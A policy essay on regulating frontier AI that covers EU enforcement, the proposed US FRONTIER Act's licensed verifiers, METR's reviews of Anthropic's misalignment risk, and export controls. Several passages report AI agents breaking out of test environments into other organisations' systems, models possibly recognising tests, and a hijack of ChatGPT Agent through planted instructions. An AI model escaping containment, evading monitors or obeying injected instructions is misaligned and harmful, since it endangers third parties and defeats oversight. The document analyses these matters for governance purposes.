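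The recruitment firm would notice the lack of a standard most when testing its software for bias. Suppose the software gives women slightly lower scores than equally qualified men. A standard can specify how to measure the gap and how large a sample to use. But whether a two-point gap is tolerable is a political question, and a committee of engineers, many of them from industry, is not obviously the right group to settle it. Legislators can't write test methods, though, and somebody has to turn "appropriate" into a number. The Commission keeps some control because a standard brings the presumption of conformity only after the Commission has listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

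### Late standards and the postponement

In 2023 the Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write the AI standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and by late 2025 they were aiming for the end of 2026. The duties for listed uses were due to start in August 2026, so firms would have had to comply for months with no agreed way of showing that they did. Providers of biometric systems might have had to rely on notified bodies that were not ready either.

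In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. As Christoph explained during the negotiations, the proposal made the delay depend on whether standards and the organisations that assess conformity were ready. The final law dropped that condition and set fixed dates of December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

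Late standards were one of several causes of the delay. Companies had lobbied for more time, several governments were slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the Act, and the Commission wanted to reduce the burden on business. But the missing standards were the best argument for delay, because even supporters of the Act could see that firms lacked the guidance it had promised them.

The fixed dates are an improvement on the proposal's conditional start, which would have let standards committees influence, within limits, when the law took effect, by working faster or slower. The duties now begin whether or not the standards are ready. But if the committees are late again, legislators will face the same pressure in 2027.

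### The Code of Practice and voluntary guidance

General-purpose models have no harmonised standards yet, and the Code of Practice fills the gap. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed it. The Commission has promised signatories more trust, and companies that refuse to sign can expect more requests for information.

Under the code's safety and security chapter, the developer of a model with systemic risk defines risk tiers, based largely on what the model can do. The developer decides which tiers are acceptable and adds a safety margin in case its tests have missed something. It goes ahead only if it finds all the systemic risks acceptable. It also sends the AI Office its framework and a report on the model explaining its reasoning.

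The developer still sets the limit, largely as it would under a purely private framework, but officials with legal powers now read its justification. Suppose one company decides that a model must never help a novice make a known pathogen, while another worries only about help for trained biologists. Both could follow the code if they justified their choices. The AI Office could challenge the looser limit, and a few years of such challenges might produce a common limit. This process is slow, but it suits a field in which nobody yet knows enough to write a good standard in advance.

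US federal guidance is voluntary and sets no limit on acceptable risk. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework explains how to find, measure and manage risks, but leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate. Later drafts by NIST's testing centre, such as the one on uplift studies, are mostly about how to measure. The UK institute similarly refuses to declare any system safe. These bodies improve the evidence and leave the decision to the developer. They can revise their advice quickly and without a legal fight, but a developer can ignore it, or follow every measurement method in it and then accept a risk that most people would find unacceptable.

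### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The FRONTIER Act, a bill still in committee in the U.S. House of Representatives, would put a general test of acceptable risk into American law. It defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" will "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". The judgement must consider the probability and size of both.

Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would not count, even though the losses would total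 $2 billion.

The natural way to apply the test is to compare expected values. A model would pass if

B > p × L

where B is the value of its benefits, p is the probability of a catastrophe and L is the loss that the catastrophe would cause. Suppose the benefits are worth $60 billion and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If the probability is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes easily. If it is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. Nobody can tell these two probabilities apart with much confidence, since there are no past cases to count. Two honest verifiers could look at the same evidence and reach opposite verdicts.

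The test also seems to let developers skip cheap precautions. In the first case, a $100 million safeguard that halved the probability of a catastrophe would save $5 billion in expected losses, but the developer could pass without it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive expects employers to spend in proportion to the risk, so its approach would favour adding the safeguard.

Much of a model's benefit goes to its developer and the developer's customers, while a catastrophe could kill people who never used it. Weighing risk against benefit also means that the more useful a model is, the more dangerous it may lawfully be. Aircraft rules, by contrast, require designers of large airliners to make catastrophic failures extremely improbable, however useful the aircraft is. Engineers usually read "extremely improbable" as less than one in a billion flight hours.

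Counting benefits is still reasonable. A rule that ignored them would have to ban every model with some risk of catastrophe, or set a maximum probability that nobody could measure. Drug regulators also count benefits, and accept side effects from a cancer drug that they would not accept from a headache pill. But they have trial data on both benefits and risks, and the patient who takes the risk also gets the benefit. The bill would be better if it kept weighing benefits against risks and added a duty to adopt any safeguard that costs little compared with the risk it removes.

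### Auditors and licensed verifiers

The bill has different outside checks for large and very large developers. A large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with its own framework. The auditor gets access to staff and unredacted records, must have no financial interest in the developer, and cannot accept a fee that depends on the result. But the auditor does not assess whether the framework is adequate, so a company could pass by keeping to a framework that requires very little.

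Illinois's SB 315, which state legislators had passed by June 2026, also requires audits. Its audit requirement is closer to this check than to the one the federal bill adds for the biggest companies. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want a single national standard, so the Illinois requirement might not survive if Congress passed their bill.

A very large developer must also retain an independent verification organisation to judge whether its risk management is adequate. The organisation's work also covers models that the developer uses only internally. To get a licence, a verification organisation must send the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security a plan that describes its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, and how it would prescribe and check corrective action and keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary must find that the organisation is independent of the AI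 industry and that every element of the plan is adequate.

A licensed verifier reports at least every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot have it softened before the government sees it. The developer then has 14 days to explain how it will address any problems, and the verifier has seven more days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. If the verifier later decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days. The verifier cannot stop a release itself, but if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

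The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence on finding any of the following:

- The verifier's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The verifier has departed from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A change has compromised its independence from the AI industry.
- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has failed to meet its other obligations as a verifier.
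- A model that it verified has not achieved acceptable mitigation.

In the last case, the verifier can keep its licence by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a strong reason to write down every concern. It also partly offsets the scheme's obvious weakness, that the developer chooses its verifier and has every reason to prefer a lenient one.

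The threat of losing a licence works better the more often failures come to light. Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier could keep its licence and clients for years. Victims could add little pressure, because the bill makes licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes unless someone can prove by clear and convincing evidence that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, probably no firm or insurer would accept the work, since one mistake could lead to claims for billions. But the immunity leaves the licence as the main thing a careless verifier has to lose. If only two or three verifiers exist, an official may also hesitate to close one.

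There may be no verifiers for a while. The duty to retain one begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an organisation with the capacity to take on a client, so it would never begin if no organisation qualified. The bill also requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many verifiers there are and how independent they seem.

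### METR's review of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, already does work similar to what a verifier would do. On 20 October 2026 it published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report. In that part, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. Anthropic rated this risk as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

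Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that the misalignment it knew about would do little harm, and that undetected severe misalignment was very unlikely. It also argued that monitoring and other controls would probably catch much of what went wrong. Anthropic listed weaknesses in its argument, including that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

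For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence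 suggested.

METR's reason for reassurance will stop applying as models improve. The review covered the models Anthropic had in July, and the company had released newer ones by the time the review was published. A verifier that reported every six months could easily fall further behind.

METR's answer is also hard to turn into the verdict that the FRONTIER Act would require. "Probably low, but the evidence could not show otherwise" is an honest scientific judgement, but a verifier must state whether the developer's measures are adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation. A strict verifier would refuse to sign because evidence this weak cannot ensure anything, while a more lenient one would sign because its best guess was that the model was safe. The bill leaves the choice between these standards to regulations that the Under Secretary would write, and that choice could matter more than the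 wording of the benefit test.

METR has since had much better access. Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and almost the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic, which announced the arrangement on 15 October, has no veto over METR's risk analysis.

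The first results, published on 5 November, concerned the automation of AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explained that its reviewers could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

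That is a legitimate reason, since speeding up rivals could increase the danger. But readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see, and METR admits that much of the evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that the field is ready for auditing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to confirm or disprove. She would rather have outside groups investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy what works, independent scientists could join the debate about standards, and everyone could see which evaluators were good.

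Cotra is right that an audit needs something definite to check, but outside review can be useful before there is an agreed standard. METR's October review was brief and had no such standard to apply, yet it produced a warning about monitoring that readers could not have reached from the public report. Reviewers should therefore report what they found and how sure they are, and governments should be slow to treat such reports as certification.

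### Self-regulation and the White House accord

By the summer of 2026 the heads of the three leading developers all wanted outside testing of frontier models, but they disagreed about who should have final authority. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares their plans. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power from the start to block a release. Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred a US-led international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. Industry would fund the body, and it would answer to the federal government. It would begin with voluntary reviews, which could later become a condition for selling a model.

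Hassabis's plan went furthest. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the kind of standards body he had proposed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Hassabis had written that the body would need substantial funding, probably mostly from industry, to attract skilled staff and pay for the computing power for large-scale testing. Later that month, Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, cited a report by the news site The Information that the companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had wanted federal oversight but went ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough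 support in the administration.

Much of FINRA's effectiveness depends on federal oversight, which the AI body would not have. FINRA is a private body funded by the firms it regulates, but nearly every broker that deals with the public has to belong to it, and it can fine members or expel them from the business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules. The AI body's founders have not explained how it would enforce anything, and a company that disliked a standard could presumably leave.

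The membership is also a problem. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Both men run competitors, so they have their own reasons to object. But Gomez's worry is fair, because large companies can afford an expensive certification process that would be a serious obstacle for a start-up.

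Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, suggests some improvements in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. He attributes FINRA's legitimacy to its thousands of members and to a board with public-interest directors who can check the influence of a few big firms. He would open the AI body to government laboratories, public-interest groups, and hospitals and banks that use frontier models. If the companies rejected their advice, these members could say so publicly or take the matter to a government overseer. This would help, but it relies on a government overseer, which the companies' current plan does not include.

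President Trump endorsed industry standards on 29 September, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and independent board oversight (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding". The accord also encourages the companies to meet regularly to set standards, and Council on Foreign Relations expert Nguyen says this probably permits the self-regulatory body.

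The accord got xAI and Meta, which had refused to sign the EU's code, to accept outside evaluation in principle. But it sets no limit on risk, so an auditor working under it could check a company only against its own limits. Amodei called the accord only "a start". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

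Amodei's preferred model, the FAA, shows how much a regulator can hand over to industry. The agency certifies American aircraft, but for decades it has let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing itself selected and managed the employees who did this work at the company. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that one manufacturer was approving about 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft.

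The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. It relied on one sensor at a time. In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a fault and correct it within seconds, so it did not treat the fault as potentially catastrophic in normal flight. During development, Boeing let the software move the tail about four times as far as in the original design, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died.

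A committee of the House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much. It found cases in which Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had failed to pass on important information. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived potential undue pressure. An international panel of aviation authorities reported that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

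Delegation has a good record apart from this. US passenger airlines had no major crash between February 2009 and January 2025, flying aircraft that the FAA had certified largely through delegation. After the MAX crashes, the Transportation Department appointed an expert committee, which reported in 2020 that the system was effective and should be improved rather than replaced. The manufacturer's engineers understand a new aircraft better than any official could, and the FAA would need far more specialists to do all the work itself. AI has the same shortage of experts outside the companies, and its products change much faster.

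The FRONTIER Act avoids one fault of the Boeing arrangement because its verifiers would not be the developer's employees and would send their findings directly to the government. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings. But the FAA missed a wrong assumption about how pilots would react, even though aviation had detailed standards and decades of accident data. AI verifiers would have to judge similar assumptions, such as how quickly a company's staff would respond to a monitoring alarm, with much less experience to draw on.

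When Congress reformed aircraft certification in December 2020, it still let the FAA delegate safety findings, but restricted this for critical design features, including novel ones. The FAA must now check the assumptions about human behaviour behind such a feature before delegating the findings on it. A similar rule would suit AI. Government experts could examine the first model to show a dangerous new ability, and the developer's reasons for thinking its safeguards will hold. They could then leave later models with the same ability and safeguards to the verifiers.

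## Making developers act

An overseer that finds a model too dangerous still has to get the developer to fix, delay or withdraw it. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, is the best-known account of how regulators do this. It presents a regulator's options as a pyramid. Persuasion forms the wide base, because advice and requests settle most cases. The next levels are warning letters, then fines, then criminal charges, and the narrow top is the suspension or loss of a company's licence. The regulator starts at the base, moves up when a company resists and moves back down when it cooperates.

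The upper levels make the lower ones work, because a company that expects a refusal to lead to a fine, and a second refusal to something worse, has good reason to agree while the regulator is only asking. Ayres and Braithwaite concluded that an agency with severe sanctions in reserve can do most of its work by talking. They thought it a mistake to begin with punishment, because it is expensive and makes willing companies resentful.

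A regulator also needs the moderate sanctions in the middle of the pyramid. An agency whose only sanction is to close a company can rarely use it, because closure hurts customers and staff and is out of proportion to most offences. The company knows this, so the threat does little to deter it. The bodies that oversee frontier AI differ widely in which levels of the pyramid they can use.

| Body or law | Fines | Power to stop a model |
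|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | None | None |
| US CAISSI | None | None of its own, but the Commerce Department, its parent, used export controls this way in June 2026 |
| EU AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| California's SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
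| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Up to $1 million per violation for each day, and $10 million for breaching an emergency order | Emergency orders |

### The AI Office's sanctions

The AI Office has had nearly the whole pyramid of enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It prefers to start with informal dialogues, and can then demand information or evaluate a model. If it finds that a developer is breaking the rules or that a model poses a serious systemic risk, Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request measures. According to Christoph, the Commission can ask the developer to meet its legal obligations, reduce the risk, or, in the most extreme case, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that does not comply.

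The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the company offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour. Such a settlement could change a developer's conduct in months, but if the commitments were vague, other developers would conclude that they have little to fear.

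The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which defines the Commission's access to models, also lets it act faster in an emergency. The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens a formal case. To do so, it must have made a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the AI Act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious harm to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects.

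The maximum fine is

F = the higher of 0.03 × T and €15 million

where T is the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. A company with a turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum of €300 million. For one with €200 million, 3% would be only €6 million, so the €15 million figure applies, which is 7.5% of its turnover. The two figures meet at a turnover of €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion.

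Basing fines on the previous year's turnover favours fast-growing companies. If a developer's sales rose from €10 billion to €30 billion in a year, its maximum fine would be 1% of its current sales. The fine can still hurt, but it is smaller than the stated percentage suggests for the companies the Office most needs to influence.

Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer can also see the Commission's file, with some limits to protect other firms' secrets. The Commission has five years from the end of the offence to impose a fine, although its own investigative steps interrupt that period. As Wilson Sonsini points out, providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. This extra time matters less each month because developers often replace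 their leading models.

Enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, suggests that a case might take about two years. The Commission opened its first case under the Act, against X, in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million in December 2025. At that pace, a case opened now would lead to a fine in late 2028, when the models involved would be long out of date. The prospect of a fine can still influence how a company behaves in the meantime, but only interim measures or binding commitments could change a particular model while people are using it.

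### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission has taken one step up the pyramid so far. In October it sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told the Act's Scientific Panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. According to Constantin, one subject of the requests was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. The panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents that day, according to the Commission's page about the panel.

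On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it could open them in December or delay them until January (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission wanted to know, among other things, whether the breaches had affected any organisation based in the EU.

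A formal investigation would start the procedure that can end in a fine, and the companies would know that the Commission thought it might have a case. It would give the Commission few new ways to gather information, since the Commission can already demand documents and evaluate models.

Whether it does have one depends partly on the exemption for research. The AI Act excludes research models from its definition of a general-purpose model, and it also exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission's theory is that the breaches could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but some lawyers dispute this.

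The Act does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", but the Commission would need a court to stretch that term to cover a test in which an agent accidentally got out and broke into a real company. The Act defines real-world testing as something a provider does to gather data about how a system performs outside a simulated environment, and these companies had meant to keep their tests closed.

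The Commission could avoid much of the problem by investigating only whether the companies reported the incidents on time or answered its questions fully. Those charges would be easier to prove, but would leave open whether the law covers dangerous tests of unreleased models. Taking on that question directly would be riskier but more useful, because even if the Commission lost, legislators would know that they had to change the exemption.

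It also has to consider how Washington would react. In July the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another digital law, and President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that researchers and campaign groups still urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of those groups, expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years. She wanted the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not to wait for a major incident.

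Touzet is probably right about the first months, because developers are deciding now how seriously to take the Office. But a weak first case would do more damage than a slow one. If a court threw out a large fine against an American developer, the Commission would lose much of the threat that gives developers a reason to attend its dialogues.

### Fixes without legal power

The UK and US institutes have persuaded developers to fix faults without sanctions. The clearest case is ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. In September 2025, OpenAI described how CAISI, as the US centre was then called, had found two security weaknesses in it. OpenAI's engineers had at first thought their other defences made the weaknesses useless to an attacker. But CAISI's staff combined the weaknesses with a method of hijacking the agent through planted instructions, which let an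 attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day of CAISI's report.

The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on ways around the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and some led to engineering fixes. Anthropic similarly reported that the two institutes had repeatedly tested the filters that stop its models from helping with dangerous biology and chemistry. One attack they developed was so general that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching them.

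These are real improvements, and the companies might not have found the faults themselves. But they had their own good reasons to fix them. A hijacked agent would have harmed OpenAI's customers and reputation, and a day of engineering work costs little. The public knows about these cases mostly because the developers chose to describe them, and a company is unlikely to publicise a warning it ignored.

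Other findings did not lead to comparable fixes. When CAISI reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models had weak safeguards, it had no agreement with the company, and people had already downloaded the weights, so DeepSeek could not have repaired those copies even if it had wanted to. The UK institute had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested by the end of 2025, yet the leading developers kept releasing models.

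The institute's results on GPT-6.2 Astra also did not stop OpenAI from releasing the model with safeguards. That may have been reasonable, and the institute does not claim to have advised against it. But if the institute had thought the safeguards inadequate, it could have said so but could not have blocked the release.

No published case shows an institute persuading a company to give up a model or accept a long delay it did not want. The record therefore supports only the claim that technical advice works well when the fault is specific, the fix takes little time or money, and the developer would want it anyway.

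### Export controls and Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department went straight to the most severe level of enforcement and ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from Americans at that scale, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, described the order as the first known use of American export controls for this kind of purpose.

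The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the export rules. It can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, without a public consultation. Wilful violations of export controls can carry up to 20 years in prison, which helps explain why Anthropic complied the same day.

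The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, rested on two provisions. One restricts exports for military intelligence purposes to users from certain countries, including China and Russia. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the first an odd choice, because the order covered every foreign national and the letter identified no military intelligence use.

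It is unclear whether letting someone use a model counts as an export at all. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Sending a company's model weights to a foreign engineer would probably qualify. But a customer who asks Fable a question sees only the answer, not the weights or source code. BIS has said in the past that potential access to technology alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

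The government could respond that access to a model is as good as a transfer, because a rival can distil the model from enough of its answers. The Harvard Law Review counters that engineers can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the finished program, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs. Another argument, suggested by law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that an individual answer might itself be controlled technology if somebody needed it to build a controlled item. However, the letter did not rely on this theory and targeted the models as a whole.

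Rozenshtein wrote in Lawfare that the government had at least a plausible legal framework. But according to Gizmodo, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, called the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". A customer sued on 23 June. The legal basis for restricting access looks weak for ordinary customers and much stronger for the weights, but Anthropic had switched the models off long before any court could decide.

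The technical reason for the order was that Amazon researchers had found a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity. Anthropic called the problem narrow. Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again in late June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had added a classifier that catches more dangerous requests but also flags more harmless ones during routine coding. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for security risks and address them.

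CAISI's part in the decision is only partly clear. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this work belonged elsewhere in the department and named CAISI. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that other agencies had not carried out a review and that the law did not require one. He did not describe a particular CAISI assessment or say that the centre had recommended the order. CAISI's part in ending the episode is better documented, because Anthropic wrote that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

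If CAISI thought even the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, it is hard to see why the department had to shut the models down. CAISI may have reached that view only after the order, or the department may have worried about a danger that CAISI's tests did not cover. The government has not published enough to tell.

### The delay to GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, the government delayed an OpenAI model without issuing an order. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time that the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

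OpenAI agreed, although it said this was not how it preferred to release models. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported that about 20 organisations got the model at first, and *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that the government had to clear each customer. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the government dropped the restrictions in early July. The general release followed on 9 July.

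No one has identified a legal basis for the request, and the government did not need one because OpenAI consented. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best products overnight. Kessler was open about the pressure this put on other developers. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, he answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

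The episode fits Ayres and Braithwaite's theory in one respect, since a severe sanction against one company made a polite request to another succeed. It also illustrates what they warned about. The department had no fine or formal warning to try first, and its order cut off American security teams who were using the models for defence. The department also had no published standard that a developer could meet to avoid the next letter. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a fair and transparent process.

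### Penalties under state law

California and New York have part of the middle of the pyramid and nothing above it. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to report an incident, making false statements about catastrophic risk and failing to follow the developer's own published safety framework. Penalizing the last of these gives some force to the limits developers set for themselves, although a company can change its framework if it publishes its reasons.

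New York's RAISE Act sets the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 set these at $10 million and $30 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down before signing the law.

A company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in $1 million about every hour, so the money alone will not worry it. The penalties may still work for duties that cost little, such as filing a report, because a lawsuit and bad publicity would cost far more than complying. They are much too small to make a developer delay a valuable model, and neither law was written to do that.

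### Whether sanctions would cost cooperation

Araujo and colleagues saw the institutes' lack of power as an advantage, and many people in the institutes would probably agree. Testers need things that are hard to specify in a legal demand, such as a model with its safeguards removed or an engineer's frank opinion of where the model might fail. If a company thinks the testers' findings could lead to a fine, its lawyers will want to check every answer, and the testers will get little beyond what the law requires.

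The argument on the other side is that goodwill lasts only while it is cheap. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €10 billion learns from an institute that its safeguards are weak, and that fixing them would delay a launch and cost €200 million in profit. If it cares only about money and the institute has no sanctions, it will wait only if the institute's goodwill is worth that much. A possible EU fine changes the calculation, but perhaps not enough. With a maximum of €300 million, the developer would lose by launching only if

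q × €300 million > €200 million

where q is the chance of paying the full fine. So q would have to be above two in three, which is unlikely for a regulator that has never fined anyone under this law. A credible power to withdraw the model does more, because the developer would also lose the sales for which it took the risk.

Real companies care about more than this, including their reputation, their staff's opinions and sometimes the danger itself. Those motives help explain why developers fixed the faults in 2025 so quickly. But the motives are weakest when a competitor is about to launch, which is when an overseer is most likely to want a delay.

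Events in 2026 give some support to the case for sanctions. In September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the UK institute, and the British government could do nothing about it. In the US, the export order did not drive developers away. OpenAI agreed to the government's request within weeks, and in August it and its main rivals accepted the framework for testing before release. There may be other explanations, since these American companies have many reasons to want good relations with their own government. Although the companies visibly kept handing over models, it is also very hard to tell whether their engineers became less frank.

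Aviation shows how a regulator can punish violations and still encourage people to report them. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. The FAA can punish them, but it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule could protect a developer that promptly told a testing body about a weakness in its safeguards, but still allow punishment for hiding the weakness or refusing to fix it.

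On balance, the fear of losing developers' cooperation is a good reason to be careful about what triggers a penalty, but not to rule out penalties altogether. There is no good evidence that advice alone works when a developer would lose a great deal by complying, and those are the cases that matter most.

### Emergency orders and powers over training

The FRONTIER Act would replace improvised letters with a defined procedure. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order would also cover modified versions and, unless it provided otherwise, later models trained substantially on the first model's outputs. This would stop a developer from distilling a banned model into a new one.

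The procedure in the U.S. House of Representatives bill has several steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it, and lasts up to 45 days.
3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
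4. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, and can renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at the time.

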